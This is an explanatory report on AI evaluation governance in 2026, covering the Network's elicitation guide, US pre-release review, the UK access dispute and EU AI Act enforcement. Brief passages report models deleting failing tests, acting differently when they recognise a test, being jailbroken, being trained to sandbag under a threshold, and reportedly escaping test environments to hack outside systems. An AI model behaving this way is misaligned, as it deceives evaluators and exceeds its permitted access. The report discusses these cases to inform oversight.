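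The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy, taken from the British procedure, is to divide the benchmark into three non-overlapping sets of questions. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour by hand on two to five questions, tries out instructions and settings on about 70 to 80 per cent of the benchmark, and uses the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only once, for the final score. The evaluator also records every setting tried and rejected.

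This removes the bias but makes the final score much less certain when a benchmark is small. If a model gets 80 per cent on a final set of 25 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 91 per cent. With all 100 questions, it would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. The guide describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share of it for tuning. Those with a small one might do better tuning on similar questions from elsewhere and saving the whole benchmark for the final test.

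### Records and faults

B could recalculate its score because it had kept a record of every attempt. The Network wants evaluators to store the model's full inputs and outputs, the automatic grader's reasoning, the exact versions of the model and the test code, and all the settings. It also wants them to label each run as a trial or a final test, so that nobody confuses the two later, and to start with small runs to catch faults before paying for a full one.

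Evaluators should also record which company ran the model. Several providers may offer the same open-weight model, but some save money by storing its parameters less precisely or limiting how much text it can take in. Two evaluators can then believe they tested the same model when one tested a weaker copy. A single provider can also return different answers to identical requests, even when the evaluator has set the model's deliberate randomness to zero.

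Other faults come from the model's behaviour. It may find the answers online, or delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. It may refuse a harmless question, which looks like inability in the final score. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and evaluators can't rule this out just because the model never mentions it. Evaluators therefore have to read the transcripts, especially those of failed attempts. For large tests, the guide allows another model to search the transcripts if people check a sample of its findings.

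The guidance recommends that evaluators check for a badly configured model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This will catch many faults, but it needs care. An evaluator who looks for errors whenever a score is lower than the developer's, and stops looking once the two agree, will tend to confirm whatever the company announced.

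### The members' answers to the open questions

Members also published separate papers on some of the questions left open in February. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* fills part of the gap left by the missing section on reporting. It recommends that evaluators disclose information by default and, at a minimum, state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The Network's own report on AI agents does not meet that standard because it did not name the models.

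The Canadian paper explains uncertainty with the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95 per cent confidence interval, 74 to 89 per cent, is meant to show how the model would do on other, similar questions, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a rough test. When both models have answered the same questions, comparing them question by question can reveal smaller differences. A separate NIST guide, AI 800-3, uses data from 22 leading models to discuss the difference between accuracy on one fixed set of questions and accuracy more generally.

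Canada would withhold questions with dangerous content, methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, and test questions that developers might train on. Evaluators could still share sensitive findings with the developer or trusted governments, and tell everyone else how they built and checked the secret questions. The paper suggests that members of the Network could keep their own private test sets. This would be a useful job for a public body, though outsiders would have to trust its scores.

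The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with finished products. A general model that invents things may get a historical date wrong. The same weakness may lead a shop's chatbot to make up a refund policy, or an agent with access to the shop's accounts to pay the wrong refund. Evaluators can learn little about these failures from a good score on a public benchmark, so they should test the product through the same connection its customers use, with its real filters, memory and tools, but cut off from live accounts.

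Evaluators should also check how an agent reached its result. The order of steps matters if, for example, a shop requires its agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying. But if the job is to update a file, an evaluator who insists on one sequence will fail agents that did it well another way. Because there is no universal pass mark, the institute suggests listing failures that are never acceptable and otherwise comparing the product with its previous version, a similar product or a human worker.

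This advice works against the Network's main aim, because the more closely a test matches one shop's chatbot, the less anyone can learn from its score about another shop's. The Singaporean paper acknowledges that results from such tests are hard to compare and that evaluators still lack shared standards for reporting them.

France's paper is about evaluators short of time, money, computing power or expertise. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, they should first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. For example, a ministry choosing a model to translate routine letters could skip an expensive study of the model's hacking ability. But a light test may miss an ability that only patient elicitation would uncover. The Network's guide doesn't specify which of its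 recommendations an evaluator with few resources may skip.

The Canadian paper mentions another post in the series, by the EU AI Office's safety unit, on the risks an evaluation is meant to test. The series has no paper on report templates. The Canadian paper says only that they are useful but must stay flexible, and links to an American template.

### Why the Network dropped "safety"

MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* focused on the dropped word. The change can easily be seen as a retreat, and the July guide gives that view some support. The guide excludes tests of a model's safeguards, including whether it refuses harmful requests, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. The members had spent most of their second joint exercise on harmful requests, so the guide would not cover their best-documented test.

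Still, dangerous abilities are among the main things AI safety institutes look for, and the guide gives assessing cyber misuse as an example of an evaluation's purpose. The members say they may cover the excluded subjects later. They have named agents as the next priority but have made no similar commitment on safeguards.

The other explanation is that a new name made it easier for the United States to stay. The Commerce Department had removed "safety" from its centre's name six months earlier, and the centre did not take part in the joint test that July. It then hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied the draft that the others built on. In its February statement, NIST justified the centre's participation as a way to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Officials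 will find it easier to defend their membership in those terms if the name refers to "measurement" rather than "safety".

This evidence is circumstantial. The official announcement gives no such reason, and Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own institute. But both explanations can be true. The members may have dropped the word "safety" and narrowed their work somewhat so that the country whose companies build the most capable models would stay.

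The resulting text shows little sign of a specifically American interest. Advice to keep logs and to separate tuning questions from final test questions favours no country's products. The members had little reason to resist it, much as B gains by accepting A's method in the test-method table, and they could add their own material. American influence may matter more when the Network chooses its next subjects, because a guide to testing safeguards, unlike one to record-keeping, could expose American companies to criticism.

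### Who uses the guidance

There is no public evidence yet that anyone outside the Network uses the July guide, though that doesn't prove nobody does. The guide is only five months old, and much of its advice was already good practice, so an evaluator could follow most of it without having read it. The Network awards no certificates and keeps no register of users.

Besides the Princeton researchers, a group of civil rights organisations responded to the American draft, in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). They welcomed the effort to make evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce, and hoped to see it expanded. These comments show interest in the guidance, but not that anyone has changed how they test AI models.

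Third-party evaluators may need a stronger reason to adopt the guide, because following it costs money and some of their clients would prefer a flattering score. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform outside certification, regulatory compliance and insurance decisions. If an insurer refused to accept scores without their settings and logs, that could do more to spread the guide than another meeting of the Network.

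## Early access to unreleased models and the dispute over British testing

Evaluators need access to a model before they can follow the Network's guide. Anyone can buy access to a model already on sale, but testing one before its release requires the developer's consent. In September 2026, Britain learned that it might also need the US government's consent to test unreleased models.

### How the British institute gets unreleased models

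Leading companies have voluntarily let the UK AI Security Institute test their models before release, as Stan notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). No Act of Parliament gives the institute a right to see a model, so if a company declines, the institute cannot order it to provide access or fine it for refusing.

Any agreement therefore has to suit the developer. The developer gets free work from specialists, some of whom have access to government secrets. In return, it has to trust the institute to protect the model and keep quiet about a flaw until somebody fixes it. The developer can also take its model elsewhere. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026, while the British press was reporting that Anthropic had bypassed the institute, the company promised "wide-ranging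 access" to another institute, which had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

A law compelling developers to cooperate would have limits. Parliament could make a British test a condition of selling a model in Britain, which might work for a chatbot with millions of British users. This condition would not affect a model offered only to American organisations, such as the one that started the 2026 dispute, because the developer would have no British sales to lose.

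### The joint tests of 2024

In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to work together on testing AI models. According to GZERO Media's *The US UK forge truce on AI*, they did not disclose how they would cooperate, but they planned to test at least one "publicly accessible model" together. By December they had tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

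Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones. The exercise on Claude also tested its safeguards, and publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models.

The hacking results for o1 show why a second institute is useful. The American institute gave the model 40 public challenges from Cybench, the collection that the Network used the following year. o1 solved 18 of them (45 per cent), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35 per cent). But on the British institute's own challenges, o1 did worse than the best earlier model at one level of difficulty. A government that had seen only the American result would have thought o1 a clear advance in hacking, which the British result gave reason to doubt.

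Neither institute could have delayed a release, and both models were on sale before the findings came out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's original access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other leading developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### What Executive Order 14409 contains

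President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a separate route to unreleased models for the US government. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of American computer systems, but its third section contains the rules on unreleased models.

That section directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The rest is a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development has crossed the threshold. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. A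 power grid operator, for example, might use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before attackers have a comparable model.

The order gave the departments 60 days, until 1 August, and put three in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The director of the NSA decides on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others in the Department of War. NIST's director is consulted on the section as a whole but is not on the list for the threshold, so the agency with a mandate to secure American dominance of AI standards has no guaranteed say in one of the country's most consequential AI thresholds.

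The order does not define "trusted partners", and it is unclear whether a foreign government body can be one. This affects how much time the British institute has to test a model before its public release. Suppose a developer gives Washington a covered model on 1 March and allows the full 30 days. The developer can then give the model to its trusted partners on 31 March. If the British institute is among them and the public release is on 14 April, the institute has two weeks for its tests. If the developer instead releases the model to everyone on 31 March, the institute has no time to test it before release, even though nobody has broken a promise to it.

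### How voluntary the review is

The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service sees a risk that this will leave gaps in coverage. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for which models are covered could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the dangers.

Events in the weeks after the order gave developers a reason to cooperate anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to ban foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies and to cyber defenders in partner countries. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because the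 ban was difficult to comply with, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. The department lifted the ban on 30 June.

City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that the office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for several days for a British exemption. It cites a source, first quoted in the Telegraph, who gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that they would probably relax the ban for every country if they relaxed it at all.

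The administration treated OpenAI more mildly, asking it to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI planned a restricted launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

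A developer can therefore decline the 30-day review without breaking the law, but it has seen the same government cut off a competitor's foreign customers at short notice. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects the industry's compliance with the order. Developers may cooperate more out of fear of a similar ban than because of the order's text. That fear also makes it hard to tell whether they think the review is worthwhile.

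### The case for secrecy and the case against

Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House reviewed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. On 9 September the framework was still secret, and organisations from the left and the right asked for its release in a letter warning of "a loss of public trust".

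There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A realistic hacking test may contain weaknesses in software that people still use, or methods that the NSA uses against foreign governments. A known threshold would also be easy to game. If a model becomes "covered" when it solves 60 of 100 tasks, a developer whose model solves 62 could train it to refuse a few kinds of task, score 59 and avoid the review. The developer might then remove the refusals and sell the same ability to selected customers. A developer that knows neither the tasks nor the threshold can't do this with any confidence.

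These reasons apply to the tasks and the threshold, but they don't justify hiding the procedure, including who decides, how long a decision takes, and what a developer can do if it disagrees. The order requires less secrecy than the White House has imposed. It classifies the benchmarking process, but its clause on the voluntary framework mentions confidentiality only to protect the models that developers hand over.

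Lori Trahan, a member of the House of Representatives, objects to putting the security agencies in charge and is a sponsor of a bill that would give oversight to a civilian body. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports Trahan's argument that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Critics also warned that the government might be deciding in private which companies get a head start.

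The NSA's role strengthens this objection. The agency helps build the benchmark, and its director determines the threshold. The order leaves it to "the Federal Government" to tell a developer whether a model has crossed that threshold, but the NSA is the obvious candidate because it knows the test. If it did this, it would both set the standard and apply it, and no outsider could detect a mistake or a favour. The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because it breaks into foreign systems and a model that is good at finding weaknesses would be useful to it. ISO's members rejected two NSA ciphers partly because the agency would not explain its design decisions, and here it may not even publish the design.

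The NSA's expertise is the best argument on the other side. Few civilian agencies could judge whether a model's attack on a well-defended network would work, and the American centre, with its small budget and vacant directorship, would struggle to replace that expertise. As a compromise, the NSA could write the tasks while a second body with the necessary security clearances checks a sample of the NSA's decisions and publishes how often it agreed.

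### Whether other countries can follow a secret standard

A foreign institute can't adopt a test it hasn't seen. In the test-method table, B could no longer choose A's method, so the two couldn't get comparable results even if both wanted them. B also couldn't find faults in the method the way cryptographers in many countries found faults in the candidates for AES.

The United States could show the test to a few allies. Britain would be a natural choice, because its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, already exchanges secrets with the NSA. Kenya, a member of the same Network, would probably have to wait much longer. A standard shared this way may be useful to an alliance, but it can't become global.

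Publishing only the verdicts would help a larger group. Suppose the government announced that two models were covered and two were not, and the covered models scored 61 and 70 on a public hacking test while the others scored 48 and 55. If the government's test ranks models in the same order as the public one, the secret threshold corresponds to a public score between 55 and 61. Each new verdict might narrow that range. A foreign government could choose 58 for its own rules, but it would still have to trust the NSA's judgement about where danger begins. But a hostile government or an evasive developer could make the same calculation, which gives Washington a reason to keep the verdicts secret too. The order provides only for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

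Even so, the threshold can affect people in countries that never agreed to it. If it determines when a developer can show a model to its partners, it may also determine when a bank in Frankfurt can use that model to look for weaknesses in its security. This gives the US government influence over access to American products, but it does not change how anyone in Frankfurt tests or builds AI. That influence would shrink if other countries' models became as good as American ones.

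### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. This was a narrower group than before. The company had extended its programme for the Mythos models to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to announcements listed on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

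On 9 September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the British institute had not tested the model, Anthropic's strongest, before its launch. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with its industry partners, including Anthropic. A week earlier, the institute had used early access to test Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which OpenAI rates as "critical" for its cyber abilities.

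On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched that week, while other accounts refer to new models in general. If Kelly is right, the institute could still have tested the models after their release, but probably with the safeguards used in the public versions.

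Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Stan also quotes a blunter explanation from the official, "Because they're American companies", and a statement that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Astra looks like an exception, but the US government may have finished its own tests before the British began theirs.

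The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's account, which said the institute would regain access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Politico's report had not named Google DeepMind among the companies that received the request.

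The evidence for the different parts of this story varies.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before launch** | Confirmed: its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan |
| **The White House asked for the delay** | Strong: a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg |
| **Anthropic complied** | Probable: Politico wrote that it appeared to have agreed, and Anthropic declined to comment |
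| **OpenAI complied** | Unknown: OpenAI declined to comment |
| **The White House reversed the request** | Reported by the Telegraph: the administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| **Narayan's lobbying caused the reversal** | Weak: the Telegraph's account places the lobbying before the decision, which does not prove that it was the cause |

The timing leaves some doubt about why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House instruction in September prompted the restriction, but Anthropic had already restricted the model at its launch on 1 September. Either the instruction came earlier or Anthropic first restricted the model for another reason. Butcher also says the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico and Reuters wrote that it "asked". No account names a law that would have obliged them to comply.

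### Whether the request came from the order

No known public statement connects the request with Executive Order 14409, but both put the US government first and other partners second, and both involve the National Cyber Director. The administration may have been applying its unpublished framework, which could contain a rule about foreign testers.

The request also differed from the order. The order covers only models that cross a threshold of cyber ability, but the official described a policy for every new frontier model. The order limits the government's exclusive access to 30 days, while the reports of the request mention no limit except the end of the American tests. In the quoted remarks, the official spoke of "our policy" and did not cite the order. Outsiders can say only that the request fitted the order's general approach and seems to have gone further.

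The official's security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown weaknesses in American networks, everyone with early access to it is another possible source of a leak. But the British institute is part of a close ally's government and had handled such models for years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly its chief scientist, told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. The Congressional Research Service says that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems may make those systems a target too. Compared with these risks, the extra danger from a few weeks of British testing was probably small, and the tests might have found a flaw the Americans missed.

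The argument that these are "American companies" treats early access as a national asset that Washington can share when it chooses, and has nothing to do with leaks. This makes some sense for a government that wants dominance, but it also discourages allies from relying on American tests or products. In June, Britain found that being an ally did not exempt it. If the Telegraph is right, Britain did better in October, although it had no new legal power and, as far as is known, offered nothing in exchange.

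The reversal also would not give the institute a right of access. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026), American developers can now share models with Britain early without coming into conflict with the administration. Developers can still refuse, and the White House can change its position again.

### The statement on incident reporting

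On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times, in a single sentence, presents this requirement as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding safety rules may be weakening.

The article names no statute, deadline or penalty to support the word "must". A presidential task force can impose a legal duty on private companies only if Congress has granted it that power or the company has agreed to the duty in a contract. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report incidents. Unless the task force can point to another source of authority, its statement is a norm backed by political pressure.

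That pressure may be enough for serious cases. A developer that concealed the theft of a model would risk a lot with a government that can restrict its exports. A 2025 California law also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, so they need a reporting procedure anyway. The pressure is less likely to be enough for minor cases. Without a definition of "security incident", one company might report every successful jailbreak and another only a stolen model. A government that counted the reports would then conclude that the more candid company was less secure.

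According to Butcher, Narayan planned to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that operate critical national infrastructure. This duty would be easier to enforce than one on a developer in San Francisco, because Parliament can penalise a British water company that fails to report a breach. But the water company may know only that an attack took place, because it lacks the developer's records of what the model did.

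### Britain and Canada

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada announced the renewed partnership between their institutes. There is no evidence that the dispute led to the renewal. The two governments first signed a partnership agreement in May 2024, and a renewal takes time to prepare. The text gives a good idea of what two friendly governments will promise each other when neither wants a treaty.

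The firmest promises are about sharing information. The Cabinet Office says that Britain and Canada will exchange technical information regularly and share sensitive reports through appropriate channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. If the British institute learned that a model could help someone attack a type of industrial controller, it could warn Canada through such a channel without publishing the method. The Network has no comparable channel for all ten members, several of which are outside the alliance.

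Britain and Canada will work on "interoperable" standards, so that each can recognise security practices that follow the other's standards. Suppose a company pays £200,000 for a security assessment in London. If Canada accepts the result, the company can sell there without paying for a second assessment. Both countries gain from this arrangement, and neither has much reason to break it, as in the test-method table. But Canada would first have to be satisfied that the British assessment was thorough. The two governments have so far agreed only to collaborate on these standards and to identify priorities for common international ones.

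The announcement's wording is weakest on the most demanding work, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the governments are only "exploring". It contains no budget, deadline or procedure for disputes, and no penalty if one side stops cooperating. It also does not commit either country to sharing a model or the full results of a test. A British evaluator who has promised a developer confidentiality may be unable to share test results with a Canadian colleague.

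This kind of partnership could improve tests of a model once one of the institutes has access to it. It would not have given the British institute access to Mythos 5.1 in September, because neither government had authority over the American company that owned the model.

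## The European Union's AI law and formal technical standards

One member of the Network, the European Union's AI Office, can order a developer to hand over a model, which the British and Canadian institutes can't do. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose models offered in the EU and to fine companies that refuse.

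### Duties on the most capable models

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, requires anyone who offers such a model in the EU to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. These duties have applied since August 2025, though older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

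Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would exceed that total in 29 days. The measure is crude because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. But the threshold is public, unlike the American one for covered frontier models, so developers anywhere can work out in advance whether the duties will apply.

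The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these risks, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

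Article 55 requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but sets no maximum score on any test. It also doesn't name the protocols or tools, so somebody has to decide which ones qualify. The Network's guide, which built on an American draft, is an obvious candidate. If the AI Office accepted it, a method that is voluntary in the United States would help determine whether a company had broken EU law.

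### The code of practice

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill in the law's details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs that chapter agrees to write a framework stating which risks it will accept and what precautions it will take, and to send the AI Office a report on each model. It also agrees to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

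Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duties behind it apply either way, and a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company not to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has promised to place more trust in signatories and has told other companies to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information, so the immediate effect of refusing the code is extra paperwork.

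Much of the safety chapter was familiar to the companies that signed it. The promises made in Seoul had already called for safety policies, and several companies had published one before the experts finished the code. The EU made this existing norm more precise and gave companies a legal reason to follow it.

### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that informal talks with developers are its first choice, and that it reserves its enforcement powers for cases where talks fail. It can then demand documents from the company. If those are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

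The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of an inspection. Inspectors may get every level of access that the company's employees have, including access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code. They can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record their tests, which helps keep the test questions secret. No voluntary institute can insist on such terms. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

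*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all offences. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

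As in the precaution table, the size of a fine matters less if nobody is likely to detect the offence. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If it thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of paying that, the expected cost is €30 million, or about half a day's sales. Launching a few weeks ahead of a rival could easily be worth more.

Detection depends on staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Pour Demain, a campaign group, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which Pour Demain and others complained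 that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### The first requests and the escaped agents

The prospect of these powers had some effect before they existed. In the spring of 2026, European institutions wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that after August the Commission would "ensure" it received access if needed. By then, OpenAI had offered the Commission one of its own models. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, though public pressure over the model may explain that offer as well as the approaching deadline does.

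The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "Simple request for information" was less simple than its title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, reports more than 30 recipients around the world. Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright.

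In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. Anthropic said the same month that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

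It isn't clear whether the Act covers what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage argue that this puts testing outside the Commission's authority. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. A company whose escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe would have a weaker defence than one whose agent ran on an unreleased prototype.

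If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap. The Commission could act only after a company had put an agent on the market, but an agent that can break out of a laboratory is most dangerous when few outsiders have tested it. The Commission would also have trouble with a model that its developer never offers in Europe. Regnier, however, told reporters in September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but the Commission has not yet taken any of these steps.

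### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

The AI Act also covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The law requires such software to be suitably accurate, but a company selling it needs to know how to measure accuracy, which applicants to test on, and how accurate the software must be. The EU leaves most of these details to technical standards.

Article 40 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards organisations. Two of these, CEN and CENELEC, are associations of national standards bodies, whose experts come largely from industry. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

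A company can ignore the standard and comply with the law in its own way, but then it has to prove to a regulator that its way is adequate. If it follows the standard, the regulator has to show that the company hasn't complied. Most companies prefer to leave the burden of proof with the regulator, so nearly everyone in a market can end up following a voluntary standard.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of compliance. Developers of the most capable models can rely on a code to show how they comply, but only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

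That regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exists largely because the standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to finish them by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and many countries were slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, so the EU changed the dates.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose models** | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
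| **High-risk by use, such as hiring or exam marking** | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| **High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device** | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is defensible because, without standards, a small company would have had to guess what "suitably accurate" meant and pay lawyers to defend the guess. But it also shows that a law can be held up when a parliament relies on a committee to complete it. The Commission's first proposal tied the new date partly to the readiness of the standards, which would have given opponents of the law a reason to prolong the committee's arguments. The final text removes that incentive by fixing the dates.

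### How countries agree on an international standard

European standards bodies often adopt texts from ISO, which writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI has about 40 participating countries. Each country's national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, casts one vote.

| Stage | What happens |
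|---|---|
| **Proposal** | Countries vote on whether to start, and at least five must offer experts |
| **Working draft** | A small group of experts writes the text |
| **Committee draft** | National bodies send comments, and the group revises the text until most objections are settled |
| **Enquiry** | Countries vote and comment over twelve weeks |
| **Final approval** | Countries vote yes or no over eight weeks, with no further technical changes |
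| **Publication** | ISO and IEC sell the standard, usually about three years after the start |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, went through this process. It describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The seller of hiring software would make someone responsible for the software, list the people it could harm, choose precautions, keep records and audit itself. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company has to justify leaving any out. An outside auditor can then certify the company for three years, with yearly checks.

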